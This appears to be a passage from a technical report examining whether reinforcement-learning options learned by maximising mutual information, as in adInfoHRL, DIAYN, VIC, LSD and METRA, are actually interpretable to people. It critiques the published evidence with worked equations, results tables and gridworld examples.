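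Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove a result of this kind under two main conditions. First, each factor must change the observation in a direction at right angles to the changes the others make. Second, every combination of factor values must be possible. In their example, a ball's position on a field can be described by x and y or by its angle and distance from the centre. Both descriptions meet the first condition. On a rectangular field, only x and y meet the second, because the greatest distances occur only towards the corners. On a circular running track, angle and distance would meet it instead, because every lane exists at every angle.

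A person would probably choose these descriptions, but Simon and colleagues argue that they match human intuition without testing this on people. In 720 training runs on synthetic data, models without the right-angle constraint fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors, which agrees with the 2018 theorem. Models with the constraint often came close to perfect recovery. The new result adds a set of conditions that a researcher can try to build into a model.

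Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this kind of theory to mutual-information skill discovery itself. They study a method in which the latent code is a direction z instead of a number from 1 to K. An encoder φ turns each observation o into a list of features, and the agent earns the reward

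(φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z

for moving from o to o′, so it does best by shifting the features in the direction of the code. They prove that, under certain conditions, the learned features equal the true state of the environment multiplied by a fixed matrix. Among the conditions are that the codes span the whole space, that changes of state cluster around the code's direction, and that an ideal discriminator could recover the code from each change. With simulated robots, the features matched the true state closely. A small fixed set of codes was not enough, however, and small sets are what most methods with numbered options use.

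Recovering the state doesn't guarantee that people can name the codes. Multiplying by a matrix can mix quantities, just as u and v mix slant and width, so a single feature might combine a robot's height with the speed of one leg. Reizinger and colleagues don't ask whether a person could describe the movement that a given code produces.

### From human data to an agent's own behaviour

Osa and colleagues make a broader claim than the three papers they cite support. Those papers support the claim that maximising mutual information can help recover categories people already use, if those categories are clear in the data and the code has the right number of values. This also requires a second term in the objective, which in InfoGAN and InfoGAIL keeps the output close to real images or human driving.

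An agent that learns from its own experience may have neither the categories nor the human data. Its early attempts can be close to random, and nobody knows in advance how many kinds of behaviour they contain, so there are no labels to score the options against. The smoothness penalty is also a weaker guide here. It favours giving the same option to state-action pairs that are numerically close, but a robot about to topple can have nearly the same joint angles as one that is barely stable, and a person would see the two situations as quite different.

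The step is easier to defend when the task itself creates distinct alternatives. If a robot can get past an obstacle only on the left or the right, its successful runs will fall into two groups much like those in the passing demonstrations, even though no human produced those runs. For a robot that only has to run forward as fast as possible, it is much less clear what the groups would be.

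## adInfoHRL: the claim for options learned from state-action pairs

Osa and colleagues call their method adInfoHRL, for hierarchical reinforcement learning via advantage-weighted information maximization. They formulate the search for options as one of "learning discrete and interpretable representations of states and actions", where "interpretable" describes an aim. In their abstract, they call the same representation "discrete and latent", and they conclude from their experiments only that the method "can learn diverse options". Their evidence for interpretability is a set of pictures showing when simulated robots use each option, with their own descriptions.

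### Peaks in the advantage function

Many different sets of options can earn the same return (the sum of rewards, with later ones counting for less). Reward alone therefore doesn't settle how to divide a task among options, and the designer has to add a constraint. Osa and colleagues base theirs on the advantage function,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the return it can expect from s on average. In some states the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), has several peaks, or modes. For example, a robot driving towards a pillar does well if it steers left or right and badly if it goes straight on. A deterministic policy gives only one action per state, so it can cover only one of the two peaks, and a policy that averaged them would hit the pillar. Osa and colleagues write that each option policy would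 ideally cover a separate peak.

Options that met that ideal might be interpretable, since each would be a distinct good way of acting, and people have words for things like "pass on the left". However, the algorithm may not fully achieve the ideal.

Peaks are hard to find directly, so Osa and colleagues turn the problem into clustering. They imagine a policy that prefers actions with a higher advantage,

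π_Ad(a|s) = exp(A(s,a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Its actions would pile up around the peaks, and a clustering method could then pick out the piles.

### The option network

The clustering is the job of the option network, p(o|s,a), which takes in a state-action pair and outputs a probability for each option o. It resembles DIAYN's discriminator, except that there is no true code for it to recover. It has to invent the groups. Training minimises

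KL(p(o|s+ε, a+ε′) ‖ p(o|s,a)) − λ I(o;(s,a)).

This objective has the form of regularised information maximisation, a clustering method that Gomes, Krause and Perona published in 2010. The first term is a smoothness penalty adapted from Hu and colleagues, in which ε and ε′ are white noise with variance 0.04. The mutual information term has a weight λ of 0.1.

The mutual information splits into two parts:

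I(o;(s,a)) = I(o;s) + I(o;a|s).

The first part measures how much the state alone reveals about the option, and the second how much the action adds once the state is known. Steering left or right around the pillar belongs to the second part, because the state is the same and only the action differs. But the network can reach the maximum through the first part alone. With two options, it could group a walking robot's state-action pairs by whether the torso is above or below a certain height. If half the pairs fall on each side, this gives the full 0.693 nats while ignoring the actions. State-action pairs therefore allow options that act differently in the same state, but don't require them.

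### Why the samples need weights

The agent has no samples from π_Ad. It has samples from its own recent behaviour, β, and groups in those would reflect whatever it happened to do often. Osa and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which counts each sample according to how much more often π_Ad would have produced it:

W(s,a) = π_Ad(a|s) / β(a|s) = exp(A(s,a)) / (Z β(a|s)).

Suppose the robot has gone straight at the pillar in 80% of cases, with an advantage of −0.25, and turned left in 20%, with an advantage of 1. If these are the only two actions, π_Ad would turn left 78% of the time. Each left turn gets a weight of 0.78/0.20 = 3.9, and each straight run gets a weight of 0.22/0.80 = 0.28. In a batch of ten samples with two left turns, those two make up 78% of the total weight.

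These weights enter both entropies. If wᵢ is the weight of sample i, scaled so that all the weights add up to one, then

p(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ p(o|sᵢ,aᵢ),

H(o) = −Σₒ p(o) log p(o),

H(o|s,a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ Σₒ p(o|sᵢ,aᵢ) log p(o|sᵢ,aᵢ).

The mutual information is still H(o) − H(o|s,a), but the objective now favours groups of equal weight instead of equal size. A group with a few good actions can therefore have the same weight as one with many mediocre actions.

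The correction is approximate. Osa and colleagues assume that π_Ad would visit about the same states as the agent's recent behaviour. They also cancel Z when they scale the weights, but Z generally differs between states because a policy's probabilities have to add up to one in each state. Cancelling it gives extra weight to states where Z is large. The advantage is also estimated by a network that is still learning, so early in training the peaks may not be real.

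### From groups to behaviour

As the agent acts, it stores its experience in a large replay buffer and in a small buffer of 5,000 recent samples. When the small buffer fills up, the option network trains on it for 40 epochs, and the buffer is then emptied. Osa and colleagues found that training the option network on recent samples worked better than training it on the whole replay buffer.

Each option has its own policy network, μₒ(s), which outputs a single action for each state. To train these networks, the program draws a batch from the replay buffer and assigns each state-action pair to the option to which the option network gives the highest probability. It then uses the deterministic policy gradient to update each option's policy on the states assigned to that option. This method calculates which small change to the policy's action would raise Q and adjusts the policy in that direction.

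This update has no mutual-information term. Mutual information affects behaviour only by determining which samples each option policy learns from, so the agent has no incentive to add odd little movements that make its options recognisable. Such movements are a risk when recognisability is the reward.

An option policy need not reproduce the actions in its group. The recorded action determines which option receives a sample, but the policy update does not use it, because the gradient is taken at the option policy's own current action. For example, option 1 may receive all the samples in which the robot steered left around the pillar. If its policy currently steers slightly right in that state, the gradient will push it further right, towards the nearer peak. Two options trained on similar states can therefore end up at the same peak.

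The gating policy then chooses among the options by their estimated returns:

π(o|s) = exp(Q(s,μₒ(s))) / Σₒ′ exp(Q(s,μₒ′(s))).

With two options whose Q-values differ by 3, adInfoHRL picks the one with the higher Q-value 95% of the time. In tests it always picks the option with the highest Q-value. It chooses again every three time steps, though it can pick the same option again. Such a short option is closer to part of a stride than to a behaviour like "reach the stairs".

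The gating policy doesn't use the option network, so the active option can differ from the one the network assigns to the current state-action pair. Osa and colleagues saw a sign of this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The option network divided the state-action pairs evenly between two options, but the agent used the options unevenly. They explain that the division depends on which states the agent has visited, while the choice of option depends on how good each option policy is in the current state. A person watching the robot would want to understand the active option, which the mutual-information objective doesn't directly control.

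### Two options against four

Osa and colleagues tested adInfoHRL on four simulated robots that learn to move: Walker2d, HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. They compared it with two standard methods, PPO and TD3. TD3 learns one deterministic policy, and adInfoHRL builds on it. The researchers also tested infoHRL, which is adInfoHRL without the advantage weights. They ran each method five times, with a different seed each time.

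AdInfoHRL earned the highest returns on Walker2d and Ant. It did about as well as TD3 on HalfCheetah and Hopper, though PPO was best on Hopper. AdInfoHRL beat infoHRL on all four tasks, so the weights help performance. The table lists AdInfoHRL's mean returns after a million steps, with standard deviations over ten seeds, and the descriptions that accompany the pictures.

| Task | Two options | Four options | Options pictured | Description of the options |
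|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,752 ± 442 | 3,404 ± 786 | 4 | One for kicking the floor, one for being in the air |
| HalfCheetah | 6,315 ± 613 | 4,521 ± 859 | 2 | One for stable running, one for recovering from unstable states |
| Hopper | 1,822 ± 626 | 1,718 ± 282 | None | None |
| Ant | 1,263 ± 334 | 683 ± 106 | 4 | All in use at the start, mainly two during stable movement |

Two options had a higher average return than four on every task. The gap is more than five standard errors on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Walker2d and Hopper it could easily be chance. These results suggest that the tasks don't contain four separate ways of acting that an agent needs to keep apart, and on Ant the extra options seem to have lowered the return. The pictures of Walker2d and Ant show the four-option version despite its lower average return. That isn't necessarily a fault in a demonstration, since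 four options give a viewer more to look at.

Osa and colleagues also compare these returns with published results for two other hierarchical methods. They remark that "the qualitative performance is also important", but they compare the methods only on return. They show no pictures of infoHRL's options, so readers can't tell whether the advantage weights made the options easier to understand. They also don't test a version that clusters states without actions, which would have shown what the state-action pairs contribute.

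### Gait phases

The best-known evidence is a set of pictures of the Walker2d robot in motion, with a coloured band showing the active option. Osa and colleagues write that the yellow option corresponds to kicking the floor and the blue one to being in the air. They don't describe the other two. For an easier version of Ant with two options, they report that the options correspond to different postures, but don't say which postures. Counting both versions of Ant, they picture twelve options on four tasks and describe four of the options individually.

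The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, knowing how the method worked. They didn't ask anyone else to name an option, predict what the robot would do next or control it. By this report's definitions, there is some informal evidence that four options are nameable, but their predictability and steerability are untested.

The match with gait phases is also less surprising than it looks. A robot that walks steadily passes through nearly the same states in every stride, so its states form a loop. Any rule that chooses the option from the state, and usually gives neighbouring states the same option, will divide this loop into segments. These segments appear as repeating coloured bands when plotted against time. K-means or a rule based on the angle of one knee would also produce such bands.

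To tell whether the options match phases of a stride, we need to know where the boundaries between them fall. Say a stride takes 40 time steps and each of four options covers ten of them. If every boundary moved five steps later, the bands would be just as regular, but an option that had matched the time in the air might begin halfway through it and end after landing. The descriptions of the yellow and blue options suggest that their boundaries lie near take-off and landing, but Osa and colleagues didn't measure how near. A researcher could do so easily, because the simulator can record when a foot touches the ground, and could compare adInfoHRL with k-means and infoHRL on the same measure. People could also mark the phases in a video without seeing the colours.

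The gait phases also don't show that the actions matter. Being in the air is a property of the state, so an option network that ignored actions could have learned to detect it. The argument for using state-action pairs was based on situations like the pillar, where two actions are good in the same state, but none of the pictures shows two options acting differently from the same position.

They also don't show what an option does by itself. Viewers see the yellow option only when the gating policy selects it, which may be when the robot is ready to kick. If a person kept yellow switched on for a whole second, the robot might kick repeatedly, run normally, or fall over. "Kicking the floor" may only describe when the agent uses the option, but an operator would need to know what the option would do in other situations. The options also all serve the same task reward, moving forward, so there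 is little reason to expect that a person could use them to make the robot turn or stop.

### The t-SNE plots

Osa and colleagues also present maps made with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. One Walker2d map shows state-action pairs, coloured by the option that the option network assigns to them. The colours form patches, and Osa and colleagues write that the state-action space "is clearly divided into separate domains".

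The colours come from the classifier that divided the pairs into options. Training pushed this classifier to be confident and to give similar pairs the same option, and t-SNE puts similar pairs next to each other, so one would expect patches of colour from these two facts alone. Many other divisions would look much the same, including k-means groups and a division by torso height. Options assigned at random would make the map look speckled, so the patches do rule out a division with no structure, but they don't show whether a patch means anything to people.

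A second map shows only the states, coloured by the active option. It is better evidence because the colours come from the gating policy and not directly from the option network. Its patches show that the agent uses different options in different situations. But we should expect some patches here too. The gating policy compares Q-values that normally change gradually from one state to the next, so neighbouring states tend to have the same best option.

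Colouring the same map with labels from outside the method, such as "left foot on the ground" marked by a person or by the simulator, would be more informative. If the labelled patches lined up with the options, that would be evidence that the options follow a distinction people make. Osa and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They also don't report the mutual information they reached or how often the option network would identify the active option correctly, so the maps are the only evidence that the options are even distinguishable.

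### What counts in its favour

Some of this evidence still deserves weight, because people do distinguish kicking off from being in the air in walking, and nobody built that distinction into the method. Unlike InfoGAIL in its driving test, adInfoHRL started with neither human demonstrations nor styles chosen in advance.

adInfoHRL's smoothness penalty favours option boundaries where data are sparse. When a foot hits the ground, the speeds of the joints can change abruptly, which leaves few samples between the speeds before and after. The method may therefore tend to put a boundary at the landing, where a person would put one too. The contact test could check this hypothesis in Walker2d.

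The HalfCheetah result is harder to explain by the loop argument, because running steadily and recovering from an unstable state aren't two parts of the same stride. If the description holds up across seeds, a display of the active option could warn an operator that the robot is unstable. To test this, a researcher could show people only the option's number and ask them to predict whether the robot is about to fall. Osa and colleagues have published their source code, so others can run such tests.

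### The same inference in related work

In *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation*, a master's thesis supervised by Sugiyama, Ghriss (2018) explains the reasoning behind this kind of claim. Ghriss observes that mutual information has produced interpretable representations in unsupervised learning, especially in clustering. Since learning a gating policy resembles clustering the states and giving each option its own region, Ghriss concludes that using mutual information to learn options is justified.

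This is a fair reason to try the method, but the resulting options still need to be tested for interpretability. Ghriss's own experiment, in a small world of four connected rooms, was discouraging because the agent gradually abandoned its other options and used only one from about the 90th episode. If the gating policy always chooses the same option, H(o) is zero, and so is the mutual information. The experiment may not be a fair test of the objective, because the printed formula subtracts the mutual-information term, although according to the text this term encourages even use of the options.

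In other work on options, researchers have used words like "meaningful" in a more technical sense. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, describe their options as "diverse and meaningful". Their method uses mutual information to learn when an option should stop. For an option that starts in state x and ends in state X_f, it maximises

I(X_f;O|x) = H(X_f|x) − H(X_f|x,O).

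Raising the first entropy spreads out the options' destinations. In a revised version of the paper, *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic*, Kanagawa and Kaneko explain that lowering the second entropy makes an option's outcome more deterministic and so "more meaningful". A meaningful option in this sense reliably ends in the same place from a given start. That would help a person predict the option's outcome if they had learned where it leads from each start, but it wouldn't make the destination easy to describe.

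Kanagawa and Kaneko's pictures look easy to describe. Four options push a ball around a room in different directions and mostly stop in different parts of it. With option-critic, an earlier method that learns when to stop from the task's reward, two of the four options never stopped and another stopped almost everywhere. But people can name a position on a floor whatever the method, and Kanagawa and Kaneko chose the best of five runs for every picture. They also warn that their options can fall into small loops and become uninteresting.

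In the first version of their paper, Kanagawa and Kaneko gave the option policies a bonus for I(A;O|x), the information that the action carries about the option when the state is known. This is the second part of adInfoHRL's mutual information, the part that its option network can ignore. The bonus improved performance in both four-room tasks but reduced it in a billiards task, where the agent had to push a ball to a goal. Making options act differently in the same state can therefore reduce performance, whether or not people find the options clearer.

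In *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, Kamat and Precup (2020) claim to learn "interpretable options". They reward an agent when its options would choose different actions in the same state, and they let options stop where their actions differ most. The reward comes from information theory but isn't mutual information with a latent code. As evidence, they provide videos and sample runs. In one task, the first option turns on the spot until the goal comes into view, and the second walks towards it. Most people could probably name these two. In a T-shaped maze, the agent switches between options in the corridor, where it can still go to either goal, and then keeps to one. Kamat and Precup call this "very intuitive", which is again the researchers' own judgement.

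In their Hopper example, the options switch while the robot is in the air, just before it lands. So an objective different from adInfoHRL's, with no discriminator or latent code to recover, also produced options that change at a recognisable point in the gait. This makes it more likely that the phases in the Walker2d pictures come largely from legged movement itself. Finding out what mutual information adds would require a comparison on the same robot.

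Later work has also drawn on advantage weighting for purposes other than interpretability. *Off-policy Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* cites it as the inspiration for a policy that blends several components, each suited to different states. The weights depend on both the state and the action the agent has learned to prefer there. This design is meant to make it easier to learn policies that change abruptly between states.

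## Why high mutual information leaves the meaning of an option open

A comparison on the same robot would show what mutual information adds in one case. A more general argument, with three premises, shows that high mutual information alone cannot make options meaningful to people.

1. The mutual information between code and behaviour depends only on how often each code occurs together with each behaviour.
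2. Whether people can name, predict or use an option depends on what the behaviour is, such as which limb moves and how far.
3. A set of options that people find clear and a set that they find meaningless can have the same probabilities.

If all three are true, both sets get the same score, so something other than the score must determine which one the agent learns. Options learned this way may still be meaningful.

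### What the measure ignores

Renaming the codes changes nothing, because the sums that define mutual information then contain the same terms in a different order. The same holds for the states. Let f be any function that gives each state a new description without giving two states the same one. Since f can be undone, someone who sees f(s) knows exactly as much as someone who sees s. So p(z|f(s)) = p(z|s), and therefore

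I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z).

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) uses this identity to explain why such methods often find "static" options that cover few states. For example, if f shrinks every distance by a factor of a thousand, options that move an agent across a room have the same mutual information as options that make the shrunken versions of those movements. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that the objective has infinitely many optima, and that training will usually end at whichever is easiest to reach. Unlike Locatello and colleagues' theorem, this argument also covers a single discrete code.

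In practice, the environment rules out some alternatives. Splitting a chessboard into black and white squares would score as well as splitting it into two halves, but an agent that moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, can't get from one black square to another without crossing a white one. The discriminator also matters, because a neural network learns some distinctions faster than others. Training therefore favours differences that are easy for the agent to produce and for the discriminator to detect, but people may not notice them.

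### Two optimal answers in a gridworld

Eysenbach and colleagues work out the best options for DIAYN on an N by N grid. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays in place if it pushes against the outer wall. Episodes are long enough that the starting position doesn't matter.

Suppose there are two equally likely codes. In one solution, the agent roams the upper half of the grid under code 1 and the lower half under code 2. In another, it walks to a particular cell on the bottom wall under code 1 and pushes against the wall for the rest of the episode. Under code 2, it does the same at the next cell to the right. In both solutions, the agent's cell reveals the code, so H(Z|S) = 0 and the mutual information is log 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum. A person would easily describe the roaming options, but might well describe both wall-pushing options as "stays at the bottom".

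The first lemma in the appendix to the DIAYN paper states that the roaming pair is optimal when the objective has no term for random actions. The proof requires only that the options share no cells and that the codes are equally likely, so it also applies to the sitting pair.

DIAYN's full objective does separate them. It is

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z),

where the last term measures how random the actions are within each option. Sitting at a wall cell requires the same push every time, which gives zero. A roaming agent can choose almost freely among four moves, worth up to log 4 = 1.386 nats, except at the dividing line, which it must not cross. The second lemma puts its average at log 4 × (1 − 1/(2N)), or 1.32 nats on a 10-by-10 grid. (The proof lets the agent stay put at the dividing line, which these moves allow only at a wall, but a policy that obeys the rules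 can also reach about 1.32.) In their experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues give this term a weight of 0.1.

| Pair of options | Mutual information | Action entropy | Total with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roam the upper and lower halves | 0.693 | 1.32 | 0.825 |
| Sit in two different corners | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| Sit in neighbouring wall cells | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Sitting in a corner scores higher than sitting elsewhere along the wall because two of the four moves leave the agent in place in a corner. The roaming pair scores highest, but only by 0.13 nats over the neighbouring cells. That advantage would disappear if an observer could recover the pair's code with only 97% accuracy and symmetric errors.

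The entropy term can favour divisions that people would recognise. Random movement is most restricted along the border between two options, so DIAYN's objective favours short borders. In two rooms joined by a doorway, this tends to give each option its own room. But the term measures randomness, not meaning, and sometimes different divisions score equally well. For example, dividing a square grid into left and right halves scores exactly as well as dividing it into upper and lower halves.

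### The same gap with state-action pairs

Adding actions to the discriminator's input gives the options another way to differ. Adding and subtracting H(Z|S) splits the mutual information in two:

I(S,A;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S,A)

= [H(Z) − H(Z|S)] + [H(Z|S) − H(Z|S,A)]

= I(S;Z) + I(A;Z|S).

The torso-height example showed that options can reach the maximum through I(S;Z) alone, regardless of the actions. They can also reach it through I(A;Z|S) while visiting identical states. For example, a robot braced against a wall might push with one motor at 1.00 newton-metres under code 1 and 1.01 under code 2, without moving in either case. The state then carries no information about the code, so I(S;Z) = 0 and H(Z|S) = log 2. The torque identifies the code exactly, so H(Z|S,A) = 0 and I(A;Z|S) = 0.693 nats, but a person watching the robot could not tell the two options apart.

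A little noise barely changes this. If each torque varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.002, the two targets are five standard deviations apart and the mutual information is still about 0.68 nats. Torques that differ by 10 newton-metres with a standard deviation of 2 give the same figure. Mutual information depends on how large a difference is relative to the noise, but a person watching needs the difference to be large enough to see.

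DIAYN blocks this route by subtracting I(A;Z|S) from its objective. A method that uses state-action pairs needs some other protection.

### What adInfoHRL's weights and smoothness penalty exclude

Osa and colleagues have a good reply to the torque example. Their agent has no incentive to create the difference, and their smoothness penalty would stop the option network from using such a difference if it were in the data.

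If the network receives torque in newton-metres and places its boundary at 1.005, the penalty's noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.2, moves a sample across the boundary about 49% of the time. If the network is 99% confident on each side, each crossing adds about 4.5 nats to the penalty, so the average penalty is about 2.2. The mutual-information term has a weight of 0.1, so the split could gain at most 0.07 from it, and AdInfoHRL's objective would be better if the network ignored the difference.

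Advantage weighting makes the network less likely to devote an option to a particular way of failing. Together, the two techniques restrict the options to fairly large differences among fairly good actions.

That restriction still leaves many candidates. Options could divide a running robot's state-action pairs by torso height, forward speed or which leg is in front. Any of these divisions could produce two groups of equal weight with few samples near the boundary, and they would then score about equally on the objective. The advantage weights don't determine which division is learned either, since they depend on how well an action works and not on whether people would notice it.

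The noise is also the same size in every input, regardless of what that input means to people. States that are numerically close can look very different to a person, as the earlier example of a toppling robot showed. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about standing and fallen robots. The reply therefore deals with imperceptible torques but does not undermine the third premise for larger differences.

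### Options that people cannot see

In *Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features*, Smith, Luketina and colleagues make the same criticism of methods like DIAYN, writing that agents may learn manipulations of the state that are "imperceptible to humans" yet perfectly distinguishable. They did not test this with human viewers, but they examined which features the discriminator used. In Ant, DIAYN's discriminator relied mainly on features that are easy to control, such as joint angles, and the robot stayed near its starting point.

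Their remedy, DIVRS, restricts the discriminator's input. The agent first learns to predict its return on a few source tasks, which for Ant meant reaching three fixed goals. A second, smaller network compresses the features used for those predictions. DIVRS then trains options as usual, but the discriminator receives only the compressed features, so a difference in knee angle no longer helps it distinguish options unless that difference affects the predicted return.

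Smith and colleagues attribute the benefit to limited capacity. With 16 codes, the mutual information can't exceed log 16 = 2.77 nats, so encoding irrelevant features leaves less capacity for relevant ones. They prove that DIVRS codes carry more information about value (the expected return) than DIAYN codes when DIAYN uses some of its capacity on irrelevant features. They assume that both methods make their codes perfectly recoverable and that the compressed features keep everything relevant to value and nothing else.

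In the main test, Ant had to reach goals in a four-by-four-metre square that it had not trained on. For each of ten goals, a program tried all 16 options and kept the best. The average return, where 1 means success every time, was 0.954 for DIVRS and 0.360 for DIAYN. But DIAYN reached 0.972 when the researchers restricted its discriminator to the robot's horizontal position. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that DIVRS adds nothing when a person knows which features matter.

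It is more useful when the relevant features are hard to write down. In another experiment, a simulated arm changed colour with the position of its tip. The agent saw only images, and the source tasks rewarded particular colours. DIVRS options moved through the colours consistently, while DIAYN's covered less of the colour range than random actions did.

These results show that the DIVRS options differ in ways that matter for the chosen tasks. Position and colour are also easy for people to name, but a property can matter to a task without being visible. Smith and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot, for which spiciness matters but doesn't show in an image. Viewers couldn't tell a mild option from a hot one by watching, though they could use both if someone labelled them.

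A person can also specify the relevant variables directly. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes an earlier method, DUSDi, that maximises the mutual information between the code and chosen state variables while minimising it between the code and the other variables. If the chosen variable is the height of a gripper, the person has decided much of what the option means before training starts.

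### Rewarding distance

Other researchers have changed the objective so that the size of a difference counts. Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), the method of Park and colleagues, usually represents the code as a vector z. They start from a version of VIC's objective in which an encoder φ turns each state into a vector and the discriminator tries to match z to the change in φ between the first state, s₀, and the last, s_T. Up to a constant, the lower bound on the mutual information is then

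−½ E‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖² = E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z] − ½ E‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² + constant.

LSD keeps the first term on the right, which rewards movement in the direction of z. It replaces the second with a limit on the encoder, a Lipschitz constraint:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

For example, an agent on a line might move right when z = 1 and left when z = −1. Whether it moves one centimetre or ten metres, an unconstrained encoder can rescale the distance to match z exactly, so the mutual-information bound is the same. LSD's encoder can't stretch distances, so with distances measured in metres, the reward is at most 0.01 for the one-centimetre move and can reach 10 for the ten-metre move. In experiments with Ant, DIAYN with continuous codes learned various postures in place, while LSD's options travelled across the floor in many directions.

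Straight-line distance between states, however, depends on the units and means little for images. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another. The output of its encoder φ may change by at most 1 between successive states. The reward for each step is (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, as in the method that Reizinger and colleagues studied. Because φ has few dimensions, it has to represent the differences between states that take the most time steps to cross. For a legged robot, it therefore represents positions on the floor rather than every possible leg pose. METRA was the first method of its kind to learn varied locomotion for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images alone.

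Under both objectives, a stride and a twitch no longer score the same, and people can probably name directions of travel more easily than small changes of posture. But distance in time is only a rough guide to meaning, since a hand holding a glass and a hand that has just let go of it are only one time step apart.

The codes are also arbitrary in a milder way. If R is a rotation, replacing φ with Rφ and z with Rz leaves METRA's reward and its constraint unchanged. When the codes are spread evenly over all directions, nothing determines which one means "north". Using such codes would be like using a joystick mounted at an unknown angle, which is awkward at first but possible to learn.

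In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that distance-based methods also ignore symmetry, so a robot may learn walking north and walking east as unrelated behaviours. They prove that if the dynamics, starting states, codes and distance measure all share a symmetry, at least one optimal solution shares it too, and they build a method that searches only among such solutions. Rotating the robot and the code together then rotates the whole path, which should help people predict an option from a new starting direction. They measured how much ground the robot covered and how fast it learned new tasks, but did not test people's predictions.

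Dropping mutual information may not have been necessary. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) shows that METRA's encoder approximately maximises a lower bound on I(S,S′;Z), the information that a state and its successor carry about the code. METRA's reward for the policy omits the part of that bound that discourages exploration. The paper also introduces contrastive successor features (CSF), a simpler method based on the same principle, which performed about as well as METRA.

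Their experiments nevertheless support the invariance argument. When they put the omitted term back, so that the policy maximised the mutual-information bound alone, CSF failed to discover useful options for Ant. Performance also collapsed when they used other formulas in place of the inner product with z, although these also bound the same mutual information. The amount of information was not enough to determine what the agent learned, which also depended on the form of the bound and on the omitted term.

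### What theory can guarantee

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that when a set of options maximises I(S;Z), each option is the best possible policy for some reward that depends only on the state. The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. These shares are the coordinates of a point, and the points that an agent can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Options that maximise I(S;Z) all lie at corners, and every corner is optimal for some state-only reward.

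That gives every option a kind of purpose, but the reward can be as odd as one point for each step spent in a particular wall cell. Roaming half of a grid mixes many policies, so it isn't a corner. Roaming tied with sitting still only because the agent had two codes. If the agent had 36 codes on a 10-by-10 grid, one for each wall cell, options that each stayed in their own cell would score log 36 = 3.58 nats. Maximising mutual information alone, with no limit on the number of codes, therefore favours narrow options over the roaming ones that were easy to describe.

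They also show that, barring special coincidences, there are at most as many distinct options as states, while the polytope can have far more corners. Using state-action pairs instead of states raises the limit to the number of states times the number of actions. But in a worked example with three states, the state-action objective still found only three of the six corners. The proofs assume a finite environment, exact optimisation, code probabilities that training can adjust, and options that don't share parameters. Neural networks used in practice usually violate at least the last assumption.

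Reizinger and colleagues' 2025 proof, which concerns CSF, comes closer to a guarantee about meaning. As the discussion of disentanglement explained, it shows that the learned features equal the true state multiplied by a fixed matrix. Besides the conditions given there, such as codes that an ideal discriminator could recover, it makes these assumptions:

- The codes are directions of length one, and each time step also changes the state by a vector of length one.
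- Under code z, the probability of a change s′ − s is proportional to exp(κ z · (s′ − s)), where κ sets how tightly the changes cluster around z.
- Averaged over all codes, changes in every direction are equally likely.

- The discriminator uses the inner product of z with the change in features, and training reaches the global optimum.
- Observations depend continuously on the state, and no two states produce the same observation.

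The invariance argument does not apply under these conditions because they tie the codes to the geometry of the state space. Plain mutual information allows any invertible transformation of the states, but these conditions allow only a linear one. Reizinger and colleagues defend the conditions on the direction of changes by citing Zheng and colleagues' measurements on Ant. However, those measurements describe the learned features, and the theorem requires the conditions to hold for the true states.

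They also prove that an agent choosing uniformly among all actions can't satisfy the conditions, because its behaviour would not depend on the code. An entropy term like DIAYN's helped in the gridworld by favouring roaming over sitting, but giving it too much weight would erase the difference between the options.

The number of dimensions also makes the codes hard to interpret. The guarantee requires at least as many features as the true state has dimensions, so each code for Ant needs at least 29 components. With fewer features, Reizinger and colleagues found that the match with the true state got worse, although the agent still did well on new tasks. A person steering the robot would want two or three controls, which is too few for the theorem to apply.

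## Variational intrinsic control: options told apart by where they end

An option is easy to describe when only its destination matters. "Goes to the far corner" is a sufficient description, however the agent gets there. Variational intrinsic control (VIC), which Gregor and colleagues introduced in 2016, before DIAYN and VALOR, learns options of this kind. Its discriminator receives only the start and end states of each run.

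### Counting options by their endings

In VIC, an option is a policy with a termination: besides its ordinary actions, the policy has one that ends the option. If s₀ is the starting state and S_f the final one, the objective is

I(Z;S_f|s₀) = H(Z|s₀) − H(Z|s₀,S_f).

Gregor and colleagues give an example with three options. Option 1 always ends in one state, and options 2 and 3 both always end in another. They argue that the agent really has two options, because choosing 3 over 2 makes no difference to the outcome. If the agent picks each option a third of the time, the mutual information between option and final state is 0.637 nats. If it picks option 1 half the time and divides the other half between 2 and 3 in any proportion, the mutual information rises to log 2 = 0.693 nats, the same as for two distinct options chosen equally often.

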